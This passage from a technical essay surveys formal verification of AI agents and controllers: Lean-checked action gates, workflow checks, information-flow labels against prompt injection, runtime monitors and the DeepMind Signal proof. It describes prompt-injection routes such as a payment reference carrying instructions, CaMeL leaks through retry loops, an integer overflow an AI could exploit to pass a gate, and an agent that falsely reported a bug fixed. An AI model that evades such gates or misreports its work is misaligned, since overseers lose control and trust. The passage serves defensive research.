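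The theorem therefore depends on what is in the catalogue. Adding a single entry that switches protection off, with h = 1.5, would break the inequality for every agent free to choose it, even if the agent would never do so. The theorem depends just as much on the attacker's catalogue. An undiscovered exploit has no entry there, and a bound on the listed moves does not limit the damage from an unlisted one.

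Such a proof also assumes that the attack graph matches the real network, that the tools compute what their definitions prescribe, and that the agent has no other way to reach the EDR settings. The plant may also be less predictable than its model. Commercial EDR products make some decisions on their own, and their behaviour can change over time, so the same policy may not have the same effect each time.

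### The same result in 40 runs

*Stable Agentic Control* tested its claims on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises, and all the claims held with margin. Lean could not have proved this, because it depends on what real networks look like. How strongly the 282 graphs support a claim about another graph is a statistical question. Horizon3 (2026), a security company whose chief executive, Snehal Antani, is a co-author of the paper, reports that the tests covered 161 organisations in 25 industries.

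The team then ran Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller 40 times, at four temperature settings, on paired records of attacks and defences. Every run ended with the same expected payoff for the attacker, 59% lower than under a deterministic greedy baseline. A greedy rule takes whichever action helps most immediately, so it can miss actions that only work together. For example, if an intruder has two equally good routes, closing only one achieves nothing.

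According to Horizon3, the 40 runs reached this outcome by different sequences of actions. The finite catalogue makes this less surprising: three hardening steps, for example, can be applied in six orders that all lead to the same configuration. The company also reports that it took about three rounds on average to reach a strong position, with 97.7% of the improvement often coming in the first.

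Another 40 runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It stayed within the catalogue every time but settled on worse values for the defender. The theorem's bound held for both models, so only a test could show that the larger one was the better defender.

The 59% is a reduction in the attacker's calculated payoff in a game where the attacker always replies optimally, not a count of prevented break-ins. A low payoff also doesn't mean that employees can still do their work, since a policy that blocked every program would lower it too. Horizon3, which sells a product that adjusts EDR policies automatically, describes the result in stronger terms than ISS supports. It says in its announcement that the system gets stronger with every policy change, whereas under ISS the defender's position may get worse for a while whenever the attacker does something new. These claims can both be true if each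 change helps when the agent makes it and the attacker then reverses some of the gain.

### Conditions on a single action

Network defence has a natural quantity to drive down, the attacker's payoff, but many agents just run commands and have no obvious equivalent. Du and Chan propose filtering the language model's commands with a barrier function when the plant has known equations, but a file system has no such equations. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses preconditions and postconditions instead.

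The agent proposes an action, and a small runtime checks the precondition against the current state, executes the action and checks the postcondition. The certificates form a chain in which the state after each step must equal the state before the next. A Lean theorem establishes that every step of a complete chain met its conditions, and its proof uses no axioms, not even the three that most Lean proofs rely on. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, protection comes mainly from the precondition, because the postcondition is checked only after the action has run.

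Koomullil tested the gate in a sandbox where GPT-5 carried out five tasks, such as removing duplicate files, with nine file commands. The rules could require that a path lie inside the sandbox or one of its folders, that a file be old enough or belong to the right user, and that the number of deletions stay within a limit. Koomullil first planned to trick the agent with instructions hidden in what it read, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly into the runs, including references to password files and SSH keys outside the sandbox, deletions of recent files, and six deletions in a row under a limit of five.

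| Harness | Unsafe proposals blocked (of 18) | Permitted destructive actions blocked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 |
| Deny-list | 5 | 0 |
| Lean-checked gate | 12 | 0 |

The deny-list, which compared each command with forbidden text patterns, blocked 28%, while the gate blocked 67%. Part of the difference is probably that matching text doesn't take the state into account. The command to delete `notes.txt` is the same whether the file is a day old or a year old. The gate also stopped one harmless request to inspect a file outside the permitted area. The last column omits this request because it wouldn't have destroyed anything.

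### How a sound gate missed six actions

Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, and the gate fell well short of it. The theorem still held, since the gate blocked all 12 proposals that broke a rule in force. Five of the six proposals it missed were the first five in a series of six deletions. The budget allowed five, so the gate blocked only the last. The other missed proposal was to move a recently changed file, which broke no rule because the task deliberately had an age rule for deleting files but none for moving them.

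Two implications are at work here:

1. if an action passes the gate, it meets the rules
2. if an action meets the rules, it does no harm.

Lean checked the first implication. The second cannot be checked without a definition of harm, and the sandbox had only a list of 18 examples that Koomullil chose by hand. For the backlog, the induction proves the second implication.

The log records which rule each blocked action broke, and reviewing the missed actions shows which rules to add. An age rule for moves would have caught the sixth, but it might also stop a reorganisation task from moving new files. Cutting the deletion budget to zero would make cleaning up impossible. The choice of rules therefore depends on what the agent is meant to do.

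The 67% does not measure the share of real attacks that such a gate would stop. GPT-5 would have refused many of those attacks before they reached the gate, which favours the defender. But an attacker who knows the rules would aim for the gaps in them, and the gate would then block nothing.

Even so, the total damage is bounded, because the agent can delete at most five files under that budget, whatever it proposes. The number of deletions so far is a state variable that the gate keeps between 0 and 5, so this bound is an ordinary safety property of the loop.

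### Gates that judge text

The sandbox rules refer to paths, dates and counts, but Koomullil also built a gate for written answers. One language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a second scores how strongly the source documents support or contradict each one. The gate withholds the answer if too little of it is supported or too much of it is contradicted. Lean checked a proof that the gate never releases an answer over the contradiction threshold. The scores come from GPT-5, so the theorem assumes that GPT-5 reads the documents correctly.

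In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the gate blocked all 264 answers that Koomullil had altered to include a falsehood. It also wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers, or 22.7% when the support requirement was stricter. A much simpler rule, which blocked an answer whenever GPT-5 found a strong contradiction, caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered ones. Evidently, most of the protection came from GPT-5's judgment, and the logic checked in Lean added little.

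A gate that compares embeddings, like the one suggested earlier for drafts, is useful only if changing a text's meaning moves its embedding further than rephrasing it does. Koomullil tested this on 209 short questions and found that it held for 20 to 30% of them, depending on the embedding model, when all kinds of edits counted. Swapping a name moved the embedding further than changing punctuation or capitals for 97% of the questions, but changing a single attribute, such as a date, moved it further than a paraphrase for only 45%. With whole paragraphs, the condition held for at least 63 of 64. Such a gate would therefore be weakest on short texts that differ in one number, such as prescriptions for different doses.

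Koomullil also combines such bounds along a pipeline. Each layer has a gain, the most it can amplify a change in its input, and a margin, the largest change that leaves its decision unaffected. The whole pipeline tolerates a change of

B = the smallest value, over all layers, of (margin of the layer) / (product of the earlier gains).

For instance, three layers might have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2, with gains of 2 and 3 in the first two. The three ratios are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the pipeline tolerates a change of up to 0.2, and the last layer is the weakest despite having the largest margin. Lean has checked the theorem for two layers, but the general version exists only as a specification.

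An agent loop is a pipeline that feeds into itself, so stability matters again. If every turn has the same margin and a gain of 1.2, the tolerated change after 20 turns is only about a thirtieth of the margin. For a loop of unlimited length to tolerate any change under this bound, the product of the gains must not grow without limit.

### Checking the plan before the run

A gate limits bad actions but doesn't show that the agent's plan makes sense. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan. It represents a workflow, a written list of steps with instructions for a language model, as a graph in Lean.

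The first layer of checks resembles a compiler's and catches errors such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written. In the second layer, every step has a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish each precondition. One workflow for fixing software bugs failed this check because its final step, verifying the fix, depended on evidence from a previous step. The workflow ran every step without the earlier conversation, so the final step would not have had that evidence. The third layer examines finished runs to find the step that went wrong. It uses Lean to check conditions that have an exact definition, and outside programs or a language model to check the rest.

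The second layer rests on an assumption about the model, called LLMExec:

for every context that meets a step's precondition, the model can produce a context that meets its postcondition.

In a verified workflow, every step can succeed but may not. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole workflow succeeds about 60% of the time, yet the LLMExec assumption still holds. A proof about a gate does not need that assumption, because it also covers the model's failures.

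Plans that pass the check nevertheless seem to be better. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. On each of two benchmarks, they then compared three workflows that passed verification with three that failed it, using five other models to run them.

| Benchmark | Passed verification | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software issues | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
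| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

Six workflows per benchmark is a small sample, and the ones that passed also tended to have better retry loops, so the comparison can't isolate what the verified property contributes. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on a good workflow. The software results support this on average, with a gap of 27 points for Gemma-4-31B. On the paper questions, however, the two smaller models gained less on average than the three larger ones.

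A language model also wrote the preconditions and postconditions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors. Nearly all of these made the conditions too permissive, and correcting them changed no verdict. The checks that mattered most for the paper questions concerned the workflow as a whole, such as whether the agent judges the answer options independently. Of 40 workflows, 21 failed the full verification, but only 8 still failed without these checks.

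When a verified workflow fails on a task, a companion method uses the diagnosis to rewrite the faulty step, then runs the task again. In one run, the agent had declared a bug fixed while tests were still failing. The method revised the instruction to require tracing the whole chain of errors and rerunning the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded. Across the five models, the method solved another 7.5% of the software issues, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempt alone. On paper questions that the agents first got wrong, revisions guided by the formal diagnosis solved about 7 percentage points more than revisions by a language model alone.

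### Tracking where text came from

Some harmful actions look fine on their own. A $50 bank transfer to a new account may be what the customer asked for, or the account number may come from an attacker's web page. To tell the two apart, software has to track where the number came from. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read.

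*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. The label U marks untrusted data and S marks secrets. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label, as does any conversation containing that value. A model's reply gets the label of the conversation that produced it, even if the reply is program code that the agent then runs. The tool that sends money can therefore refuse any argument marked U without anyone having to inspect the text for signs of an attack.

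Tracking is easy to get wrong, as Garby and colleagues show with CaMeL, a leading defence of the same general kind. The following program, a version of a classic example, reveals whether a secret balance is above a threshold:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes False and receives a secret label. The fourth line does nothing, so `rich` keeps its value and its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only on the branch the program takes, but this leak depends on the branch it skips. LLMbda prevents the same trick in its conversations by stopping the program when a secret decision is about to change a public one.

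An observer may notice that the program stopped and learn one bit of information from it, which is usually tolerable. But CaMeL runs its checks inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and the labels do not cover this loop, so an attacker can read out the whole secret one bit at a time through repeated retries. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the labelled program.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference, which compares two runs that differ only in secret data that an observer may not see. Because a language model's answers are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what the observer sees. It guarantees that if we take the larger of the two probabilities for each output, these values add up to at most 1. Suppose the agent answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with 0.3 under one secret, and with 0.5 and 0.4 under another, and otherwise never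 finishes. The larger values are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the theorem allows this. If a program always finishes, the two distributions must be identical. For example, the theorem rules out probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under one secret and 0.5 and 0.5 under the other, because the larger values add up to 1.1.

To prove this, Garby and colleagues defined a second way of running programs that skips any computation once its label rises above the observer's level. This version never uses the hidden data, so its result cannot depend on them. It also gives every visible output at least as much probability as the real run does, which provides the common upper limit the theorem needs. The theorem covers every program in the language, so it holds whatever code the model writes. In ISS terms, hidden data are a disturbance whose gain on the visible part of the state is zero, apart from the effect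 of not finishing.

Practical agents need exceptions. An agent that sorts incoming email has to use a category read from an untrusted message, so LLMbda has an explicit command, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted. If the program first maps the category to one of four fixed tags, the sender can influence at most two bits. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot leak secrets, but it doesn't protect against a program that endorses data it shouldn't.

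Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Error messages from real data in its retry loop would make every later plan untrusted, so the agent practises on a simulated account until its plan works, and only then runs the plan on the real data. Without attacks, three models each completed between 31 and 36 of 48 task runs, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded in the attack tests. With endorsement switched off for two of the models, none of 864 attacks succeeded, but one model's completed runs fell from 36 to 30 and the other's from 31 to 26.

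With its policy checks on, CaMeL also resisted all 588 attacks, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs. With the checks off, it completed 32 or 34, depending on the model, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. Because so few attacks succeed even with the checks off, the benchmark is weak evidence of which system is more secure. The theorem and the leaks that Garby and colleagues found by reading CaMeL's code are better evidence for LLMbda.

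The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a bank's transaction list is labeled as trusted, an attacker can send the customer one cent with an instruction in the payment reference, and the agent will treat the instruction as the bank's own data.

### Several agents behind one wrapper

A wrapper can also change what agents stand to gain. In the stag hunt game, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so a cautious player defects. *Lean-Verified Handshake* describes a wrapper that takes a binding declaration from every agent, and proves in Lean that declaring cooperation is then never worse than declaring defection.

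One rule with this effect would let the agents cooperate only if all of them declare that they will, and would otherwise make them all defect, so no agent could end up cooperating alone. The agents don't need to read each other's code, which earlier proposals required and which is impractical with language models. The theorem is about incentives, so a confused agent can still make the wrong declaration.

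### Is this only the easy part?

The obvious objection to such proofs is that they don't show what people want to know, such as whether the bug is fixed or whether the customer really meant to send the money. A catalogue check can't answer these questions, and a kernel-checked proof may give a trivial guarantee more authority than it deserves. Koomullil largely concedes this, distinguishing computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is right about the world and which Koomullil does not attempt. Lean4Agent has a similar limit because it assumes that the model can do each step.

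But the software around the model is harder to get right than the objection implies. CaMeL was designed to track information carefully, yet it still leaked through a skipped branch and an ordinary retry loop. Both faults would exist even with a perfect language model. Proving properties of the surrounding software can reveal these faults or rule them out, and the proof stays valid when the team changes the model.

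Koomullil replies that every guarantee about natural language depends on some judgment by a model or a person, and that a formal certificate at least lists the judgments it depends on. An assessor can then reject one of them, which is impossible with a single confidence score. This defence is fair, but a listed assumption can still be false, as the missed move in the sandbox shows.

The disagreement is mostly about whether harm shows up in something the gate can read. A gate can read the length of a backlog or a count of deleted files, but it can't distinguish a helpful answer from a subtly wrong one. Designers have some control over what the gate can read. If an agent that writes prescriptions has to enter the dose in a numeric field instead of free text, and the pharmacy dispenses only what the field contains, a one-line rule can cap the dose. The cap will stop an overdose, but a doctor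 still has to decide whether the patient needs the drug.

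## From the proved model to the running code

The backlog theorem is about real numbers and fresh readings, but the gate that a team installs is a program. Getting from the theorem to the running gate takes four steps: replacing real numbers with machine numbers, writing the model as source code, compiling that code into a binary (the file of instructions that the processor runs), and running the binary with a real clock, sensors and actuators. The guarantee can fail at any of these steps even though the theorem is still true.

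### Machine numbers and source code

In Lean, the 0.3 in the backlog theorem is exactly 3/10. The nearest 64-bit floating-point number is slightly smaller, about 0.29999999999999998890, so a gate that compares against it lets through corrections that are slightly too weak. This raises the long-run limit above 10 by less than 10⁻¹⁵ tasks. The difference is too small to notice, but it makes the theorem's hypothesis about the gate false, so the theorem doesn't apply to the running code.

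Tasks come whole, so the team can avoid fractions. The gate could require that u have the opposite sign to x and that

3·|x| ≤ 10·|u| ≤ 7·|x|.

In exact arithmetic this is the same as the old rule, but when the deviation is 1, no whole number u passes, because 10·|u| would have to lie between 3 and 7. The program needs a special case for that deviation, such as doing nothing, and the proof has to cover it.

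The multiplication by 10 can also cause a worse error, because many programs keep integers in 32 bits and drop whatever doesn't fit, which can make a result wrong by a multiple of 2³². If the deviation is 100 and the AI proposes removing 429,496,780 tasks, ten times that is 4,294,967,800, which exceeds 2³² by 504. The program therefore computes 504, which is between 300 and 700, and accepts the proposal. At this deviation the gate accepts 201 different sizes of correction, of which only 41 are legitimate. A random proposal has about a one in 13 million chance of being one of the other 160, but an AI trying to get past the gate can calculate one with simple arithmetic.

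An attempt to prove the source code correct would fail at that multiplication and reveal the fault. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one way to do such proofs. The Aeneas tools translate a Rust program into Lean definitions, and people or AI agents prove properties of those definitions. Rust's ownership rules limit which parts of a program can change the same memory, which spares the prover a lot of tedious reasoning. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the company uses these tools on new code in the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. The proof covers the source code, but it still relies on the translation into Lean and the Rust compiler being correct.

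The robot controller in Anand and Knepper's *ROSCoq* (2015) is written in Rocq and uses exact real numbers instead of machine numbers. It computes them to whatever precision it needs, so there is no rounding error to analyse.

### From source to binary

Compilers reorder, merge and delete operations to make programs faster, and a mistake can break a correct program. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. CompCert, whose proof is in Rocq, compiles C to assembly language. CakeML, whose proof is in the proof assistant HOL4, compiles a functional programming language to machine code. Each proof covers every program that the compiler accepts.

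With translation validation, the compiler can stay unverified. A checker takes a program's source and compiled versions and tries to prove that they have the same meaning. This is often easier than verifying the compiler, but the check has to run again for each program, and it may fail even when the translation is correct.

Developers can also prove properties of the binary instead of the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard library code it contains. This approach doesn't require trusting a compiler, and it works for any programming language, but the trusted base includes a formal description of the processor's instructions and of the operating system's responses. Leip notes that x86 is harder to describe than newer designs such as RISC-V,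 but far more computers use it.

Such descriptions normally specify what each instruction computes and not how long it takes. For a control loop that is a serious gap.

### Readings two steps old

Suppose the gate's code is perfect but the readings arrive two steps late. The AI always picks c = 0.7, which the gate allows. The correction at step k is then −0.7·x(k−2), and without disturbance

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.7·x(k−2).

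If the deviation has been 100 for a while when the loop starts, the first ten steps are:

| Step | Correction sent just before | Deviation with the delay | Deviation with fresh readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −70 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | −70 | −40 | 9 |
| 3 | −70 | −110 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −21 | −131 | 0.8 |
| 5 | +28 | −103 | 0.2 |
| 6 | +77 | −26 | 0.1 |
| 7 | +91.7 | 65.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 | +72.1 | 137.8 | 0.0 |
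| 9 | +18.2 | 156.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −46.0 | 110.0 | 0.0 |

The loop diverges, with peaks of 131, 156, and then 182 at step 14. At step 2 the backlog is 40 below target, but the loop removes another 70 tasks because its latest reading is 100.

The largest c that this delay tolerates follows from a short calculation. Trying x(k) = z^k in the equation gives z³ = z² − c, where z may be a complex number. The swings keep their size when z has length 1, so write z = cos θ + i·sin θ. The imaginary parts then require sin 2θ = sin 3θ, which first holds at θ = π/5, and the real parts give

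c = cos 2θ − cos 3θ = 2·cos(2π/5) ≈ 0.618.

The swings die out below this value and grow above it. The limit is 2 with a fresh reading, 1 with a reading one step old, and 0.445 with a reading three steps old. At five steps it is 0.285, so the loop would diverge under every constant c that the gate permits. These limits assume that c never changes, and an AI that varies c may be able to destabilise the loop sooner.

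The theorem `backlog_bound` is still valid, but it no longer applies to the loop. Its second line assumes that each correction is −c times the current deviation, for some c between 0.3 and 0.7. At step 1 the deviation is 30, so the correction should be between −9 and −21, but the loop sends −70. The gate can't detect this because it checks proposals against the same outdated reading.

The team could repair the loop by having the software estimate the current deviation. It knows the last two corrections, so it can add them to the old reading, and only the last two disturbances are missing from the sum. The estimate is therefore wrong by at most 6. If the gate applies its rule to the estimate, the one-step bound becomes

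|x(k+1)| ≤ (1 − c)·|x(k)| + 6·c + 3,

which leads to a limit of 16 for c between 0.3 and 0.7. The delay then costs 6 tasks of accuracy instead of the whole guarantee, provided that it is exactly two steps and the team really carried out the last two corrections.

Other mismatches do less damage. If the gate misses a step, a deviation of 10 can grow to 13 before shrinking again. If the team can clear no more than 20 tasks per step, a deviation of 100 may shrink only to 83, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 73, but the deviation still approaches the same limit of 10. An engineer can't tell which mismatches are harmless without working through a model that includes them.

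### HELIX: from a formula to LLVM code

*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2025) translates a formula into low-level code, with proofs in Rocq. Its example is a safety monitor for a ground robot. About every 20 milliseconds, the robot measures its distance to an obstacle that may be moving. The monitor then checks whether it is safe to go on, and if not, the robot brakes. The aim is passive safety, meaning the robot never hits anything while it is moving, though the obstacle may still run into the robot once it has stopped.

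The robot may continue if

distance > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)),

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration, V the obstacle's greatest speed and ε the time between two measurements. The first term is the robot's braking distance. Braking takes v/b seconds, and the second term is how far the obstacle can come in that time. The last term covers the period before the next measurement, when the robot can't react and may be speeding up. At 2 metres per second, with b = 2, A = 1, V = 1 and ε = 0.02, the three terms are 1, 1 and about 0.09, so the robot needs a little over 2.09 metres.

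An earlier project proved in KeYmaera X that the formula is sound for the robot's equations of motion. HELIX then takes it through a chain of languages, each closer to the machine:

| Language | What is new | How HELIX justifies the step |
|---|---|---|
| HCOL | a network of elementary vector operations | a lemma for each rewriting rule |
| Σ-HCOL | loops over the entries of a vector | a lemma for each rewriting rule |
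| MSHCOL | blocks of memory instead of vectors | an automatic proof for each program |
| RHCOL | step-by-step instructions on real numbers | an automatic proof for each program |
| FHCOL | 64-bit floating-point numbers and machine integers | no general proof; numerical analysis for each application |
| LLVM IR | code that many compilers can turn into machine code | a compiler with a correctness proof, with some caveats |

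In HCOL, the monitor checks whether a polynomial in v is less than a distance. For the values above, the polynomial is 0.25·v² + 0.53·v + 0.0303. The distance is the larger of the differences in the two coordinates. This is never more than the straight-line distance, so using it makes the monitor err towards braking. In Σ-HCOL, a loop over the three terms computes the polynomial, and a loop over the two coordinates computes the distance.

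An older program called SPIRAL chooses the rewriting steps. It has 20 years of heuristics for producing fast code, and nobody has verified them. HELIX takes each step that SPIRAL suggests and repeats it using a proved lemma. If a step changed the program's meaning, HELIX would reject it and report an error. SPIRAL can therefore stay outside the trusted base, as can the search for Lyapunov functions.

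The step from RHCOL to FHCOL can't preserve the meaning exactly, because the program before it uses real numbers and the one after it rounds. For most calculations, showing that the two results are close would be enough, but the monitor's answer is yes or no, and a tiny error can flip it. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly greater than 0.3, so a program that tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 > 0.3 answers yes when the correct answer is no. For the robot, the analysis has to show in particular that the program never answers "safe" when the formula gives "unsafe". A common way to do this is to bound the total rounding error and make the program require that much extra distance.

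Such a bound depends on the size of the inputs. If the positions are map coordinates of around 5,000,000 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are half a metre apart, and an error of that size matters to a robot that needs 2.09 metres. HELIX uses 64-bit numbers, which are about a billionth of a metre apart at that scale.

The general guarantee is that the LLVM program gives the same results as the formula, to the accuracy established by the numerical analysis, as long as no input is NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). For the robot, Zaliva and colleagues go further and state the final theorem in terms of safety instead of numerical accuracy. If the formula correctly models safety, a robot that relies on the compiled monitor remains safe at all times.

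The proof stops at LLVM code because LLVM had no verified way to translate it into machine code. The formula was proved in a different prover, so a person has to confirm that it means the same thing in both projects. The proof also assumes that the sensor never delivers NaN or a wrong position, and that ε is the true interval between measurements. If a busy processor ran the monitor every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.02, the robot would need about 2.93 metres, but the program would still accept 2.1.

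### VeriPhy and runtime monitors

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy* to translate a proved model into machine code. The model covers the controller and plant together, and its safety proof is in KeYmaera X. A simple example is a robot that drives straight towards an obstacle at a speed of up to V and can change its speed at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the robot may drive only if the obstacle is at least ε·V away, and otherwise it must stop. It can't travel more than ε·V before its next decision, so it never reaches the obstacle.

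VeriPhy turns the model and its proof into an executable program in several steps:

1. It derives two conditions from the model, each with a proof. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is one that the model allows. The plant monitor tests whether the next sensor reading is one that the model could have produced.
2. It wraps any controller, however unreliable, in a loop that uses both tests. If an action fails the first test, the loop sends a fallback action instead, such as stopping.
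3. It replaces real numbers with pairs of machine integers that enclose the true value. When a pair is too wide to settle a comparison, the test counts as failed, so rounding can cause a needless stop but not a collision.
4. It writes the loop in CakeML, and the verified compiler produces the machine code.

The result is a theorem about the machine code, which states that the robot stays safe as long as the plant monitor's test keeps passing. The proofs span KeYmaera X, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, so the trusted base includes the transfer of statements between the three, as well as the drivers that read the sensor and turn the wheels. Bohrer and colleagues tried the program on an inexpensive wheeled robot.

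The controller monitor is a gate, so the design suits an AI controller well. The plant monitor is new. It addresses the weakness that the delay exposed, a proof whose assumptions have stopped being true. For the backlog, the model allows any disturbance of up to 3, so a plant monitor would check after every step that

|x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k)| ≤ 3,

using the reported deviations. In the delayed loop the first reading is 100 and the first correction is −70, so the next reading should lie between 27 and 33. It is 100 again, because the sensor is still reporting the past. The monitor raises the alarm after a single step, long before the swings grow.

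The theorem doesn't cover what happens after an alarm, so the designer has to choose the response. The gate's usual fallback, −0.5·x, has a gain that happens to be below 0.618, so it would settle this loop if nothing disturbed it. With readings three steps old, it would diverge too. A fallback should therefore depend on as little of the failed model as possible. Stopping is a workable fallback for a robot on flat ground but not for a drone in the air.

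A monitor also cannot detect a constant sensor error. If the sensor always misses 20 tasks, the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next. Random sensor errors make the threshold hard to set. If each reading can be wrong by 1, a disturbance of 3 can look like 5, so a threshold of 3 causes false alarms. A threshold of 5 avoids them but can miss an actual disturbance of 7. The monitor also detects a violation only after it has happened. That is usually early enough for a backlog, but too late for a robot if the first sign of a wrong distance is a collision.

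### How far existing proofs reach

The table lists verified controllers and monitors from roughly the past decade. "Model" means the proof covers equations or a mathematical description of the controller, but not the program that runs. The table includes VeriDrone, the Rocq project that leaves some proofs to SMT solvers, for its quadcopter controllers. These enforce limits such as a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross.

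| Controller | Property | Prover | Proof reaches | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCoq robot (2015) | ends near its target position | Rocq | source | wheeled robot |
| VeriDrone quadcopter (2016) | safety | Rocq | model | real flights |
| Rouhling's inverted pendulum (2018) | convergence | Rocq | model | none known |
| VeriPhy robot (2018) | safety | KeYmaera X, Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 | binary | wheeled robot |
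| Gleirscher and colleagues' pendulum (2024) | stability | KeYmaera X | model | none known |
| Zaliva and colleagues' robot monitor (2025) | safety | KeYmaera X, Rocq | LLVM code | none known |
| Daggitt and colleagues' drug dosing (2026) | safety | Rocq, with the solver Marabou | model, including the network's weights | none known |
| *Stable Agentic Control* (2026) | ISS | Lean | model | 282 attack graphs from real enterprises |

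Only VeriPhy combines a proof about the binary with a trial on hardware. The proofs that reach low-level code all concern safety, while the stability and ISS proofs stop at the model. One likely reason is that a safety monitor can decide each case from the current readings, so its code proof covers a single short calculation, whereas a stability proof has to track rounding errors as they feed back through the loop. This isn't a fundamental obstacle, because an ISS proof can treat those errors as an extra disturbance.

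Until recently, cost was a good enough explanation for the shortage of such proofs.

### The Signal proof and the falling cost of code proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), AI agents verified Signal's core protections down to the level of machine instructions. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), calls these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after a break-in.

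Agents first drafted the specifications with human guidance, and experts reviewed every one, according to the announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The team also needed a Lean description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved statement. The proofs rest on the specifications and the processor description, which people have to trust. Together these come to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the size of the proofs.

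Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of the proof deal with the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million with the binary. Most verified controllers lack the second part, which connects the design to the machine code and here took more than four times as many lines as the first.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. The team put two old bugs back into test versions of the code, and the system proved that each version violated a security theorem, so the method can distinguish at least some bad code from good. But the binary was a small test program linked to Signal's library, not the whole app. It covered one-to-one conversations and left out key generation, and the theorems assume that the underlying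 cryptographic operations are secure.

Earlier projects of this kind took far longer. The usual estimates, which Tom's Hardware repeats without the unit, are 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel and six for CompCert. The comparison is rough because the programs and their properties differ, and because four weeks of calendar time doesn't include the price of running the agents. Smaller projects also suggest that AI speeds up verification. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check in the programming language Move. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produced a new proof of a library whose developers had spent five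 months on their own proof with a team of three. The system also verified a second library, which nobody had verified before.

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up a larger share of the work. Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications and conclude that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". As an example of what can go wrong, the security firm Symbolic Software (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification of a verified cryptographic library and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete.

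### Why a controller also needs a plant model

A gate like the backlog's has a few dozen lines of code. If agents can verify the core of Signal in a month, an ordinary engineering team should be able to produce a proof about the gate's binary. That proof would catch the 32-bit overflow, but it would still succeed when the delay makes the backlog diverge, because the gate's program meets its specification in all ten steps of the delayed loop. At each step, it receives a reading, checks that the correction is between 30% and 70% of that reading, and sends the correction on.

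Signal's security properties concern the messages that go in and out of a program. The attacker may read and change anything on the network, so the proof needs no measurements of how real networks behave. It does assume that an attacker can't solve certain mathematical problems, but those assumptions are the same for every user. A stability theorem instead concerns the plant, and its assumptions, such as the age of the readings and the size of the disturbances, differ from one team to the next.

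The model of the plant also can't allow arbitrary behaviour, unlike the model of Signal's attacker. If w had no limit, no controller could keep the backlog within any bound. A useful theorem therefore has to assume that the plant won't behave in certain ways, and someone has to measure whether the real plant meets that assumption. An AI agent can propose equations for the plant and prove theorems about them, but the kernel has no access to the plant itself. For the backlog, someone has to compare the timestamp on each reading with the clock.

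## Checking that a machine-checked proof says what is claimed

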